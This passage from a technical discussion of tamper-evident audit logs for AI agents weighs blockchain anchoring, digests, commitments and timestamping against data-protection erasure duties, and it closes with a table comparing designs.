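Anchoring means recording a log's latest digest somewhere the operator can't rewrite, such as a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices.

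The operator may face a greater problem later if it needs to remove something. The EDPB explains that changing old data on a blockchain requires every participant to update or delete their copy, and some copies may still survive. If the designers didn't plan for deletion, complying with the law may mean deleting the whole blockchain, and the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

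If an operator publishes a bare digest of each payment's arguments on a public blockchain and realizes a year later that people can guess the arguments, it can't delete the digests, and salting new records doesn't protect the old ones. In a private log, it could delete the digests or start a new chain with salts. Guessing also becomes easier over time as computers get faster and more customer lists leak.

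Keyed digests and encryption reduce the immediate risk but leave a long-term one. If a key leaks ten years later, anyone with a copy of the blockchain can use it on every record the key covers, and the operator can't replace those records. The EDPB also warns that even state-of-the-art encryption will be "overtaken by time" if the blockchain lasts indefinitely.

The risk depends heavily on what the operator publishes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one 32-byte digest for each batch, and Sharif suggests publishing the closing digest of a session. An outsider with only one of these published digests would have to reconstruct all the records behind it to test a guess. Someone who also has the log can test guesses against the digests inside it, but the operator can at least delete its own copy of the log.

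*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends anchoring routine events in batches, but suggests that operators may need to anchor high-impact events individually, including external tool calls and data transfers. Its examples use plain SHA-512 digests. An operator that anchored high-impact events individually using plain digests would permanently publish a separate digest for each of the actions most likely to involve an account number.

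If an operator has to publish something about an individual record, a perfectly hiding commitment is the safest of these options. The EDPB considers such a commitment useless to others once the operator has deleted the original data and the random value. With a Pedersen commitment, even a future mathematical advance would not reveal the payee.

Many operators don't need a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both parties already agree on whom to trust. *Mandato* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions against signed instructions, replaces sensitive argument values with hash commitments, combines batches of records into Merkle roots and sends the roots to a timestamping service. The operator keeps the service's signed timestamp with its log as outside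 evidence of the log's age, without having to publish anything permanently.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that keys and salts are long and random, and that "erasure" includes backups.

| Design | What an auditor can check | Who could still guess or link values | Secrets to keep | What remains after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Everything the filter left readable | Anyone with the log can read and link the values that the filter missed | None | Nothing, if the operator deletes the whole entry |
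| Exclusion | That a call took place, when and for whom | Nobody can guess arguments from the log, but user identifiers still link calls | None | The record of the call, without its arguments |
| Bare digest | Whether a supplied value matches exactly | Anyone with the log can do both | None | A digest that people can still guess, unless the operator deletes it too |
| Salted commitment | Each field that the operator reveals | Only someone with the salts | A salt for every field | A digest that nobody can test, once the salt is gone |
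| Keyed digest | Whether a supplied value matches, using the key or the operator's help | Key holders can guess, and anyone with the log can link records made with the same key | Every key whose records may need checking | A digest that key holders can test until the operator destroys the key for all its records |
| Encrypted content with short retention | Everything, until the operator clears it | Key holders can read the content, and anyone with the log can guess it if a bare digest is beside it | The decryption keys | The decision, the time and any digest, which people can still guess if it is bare |
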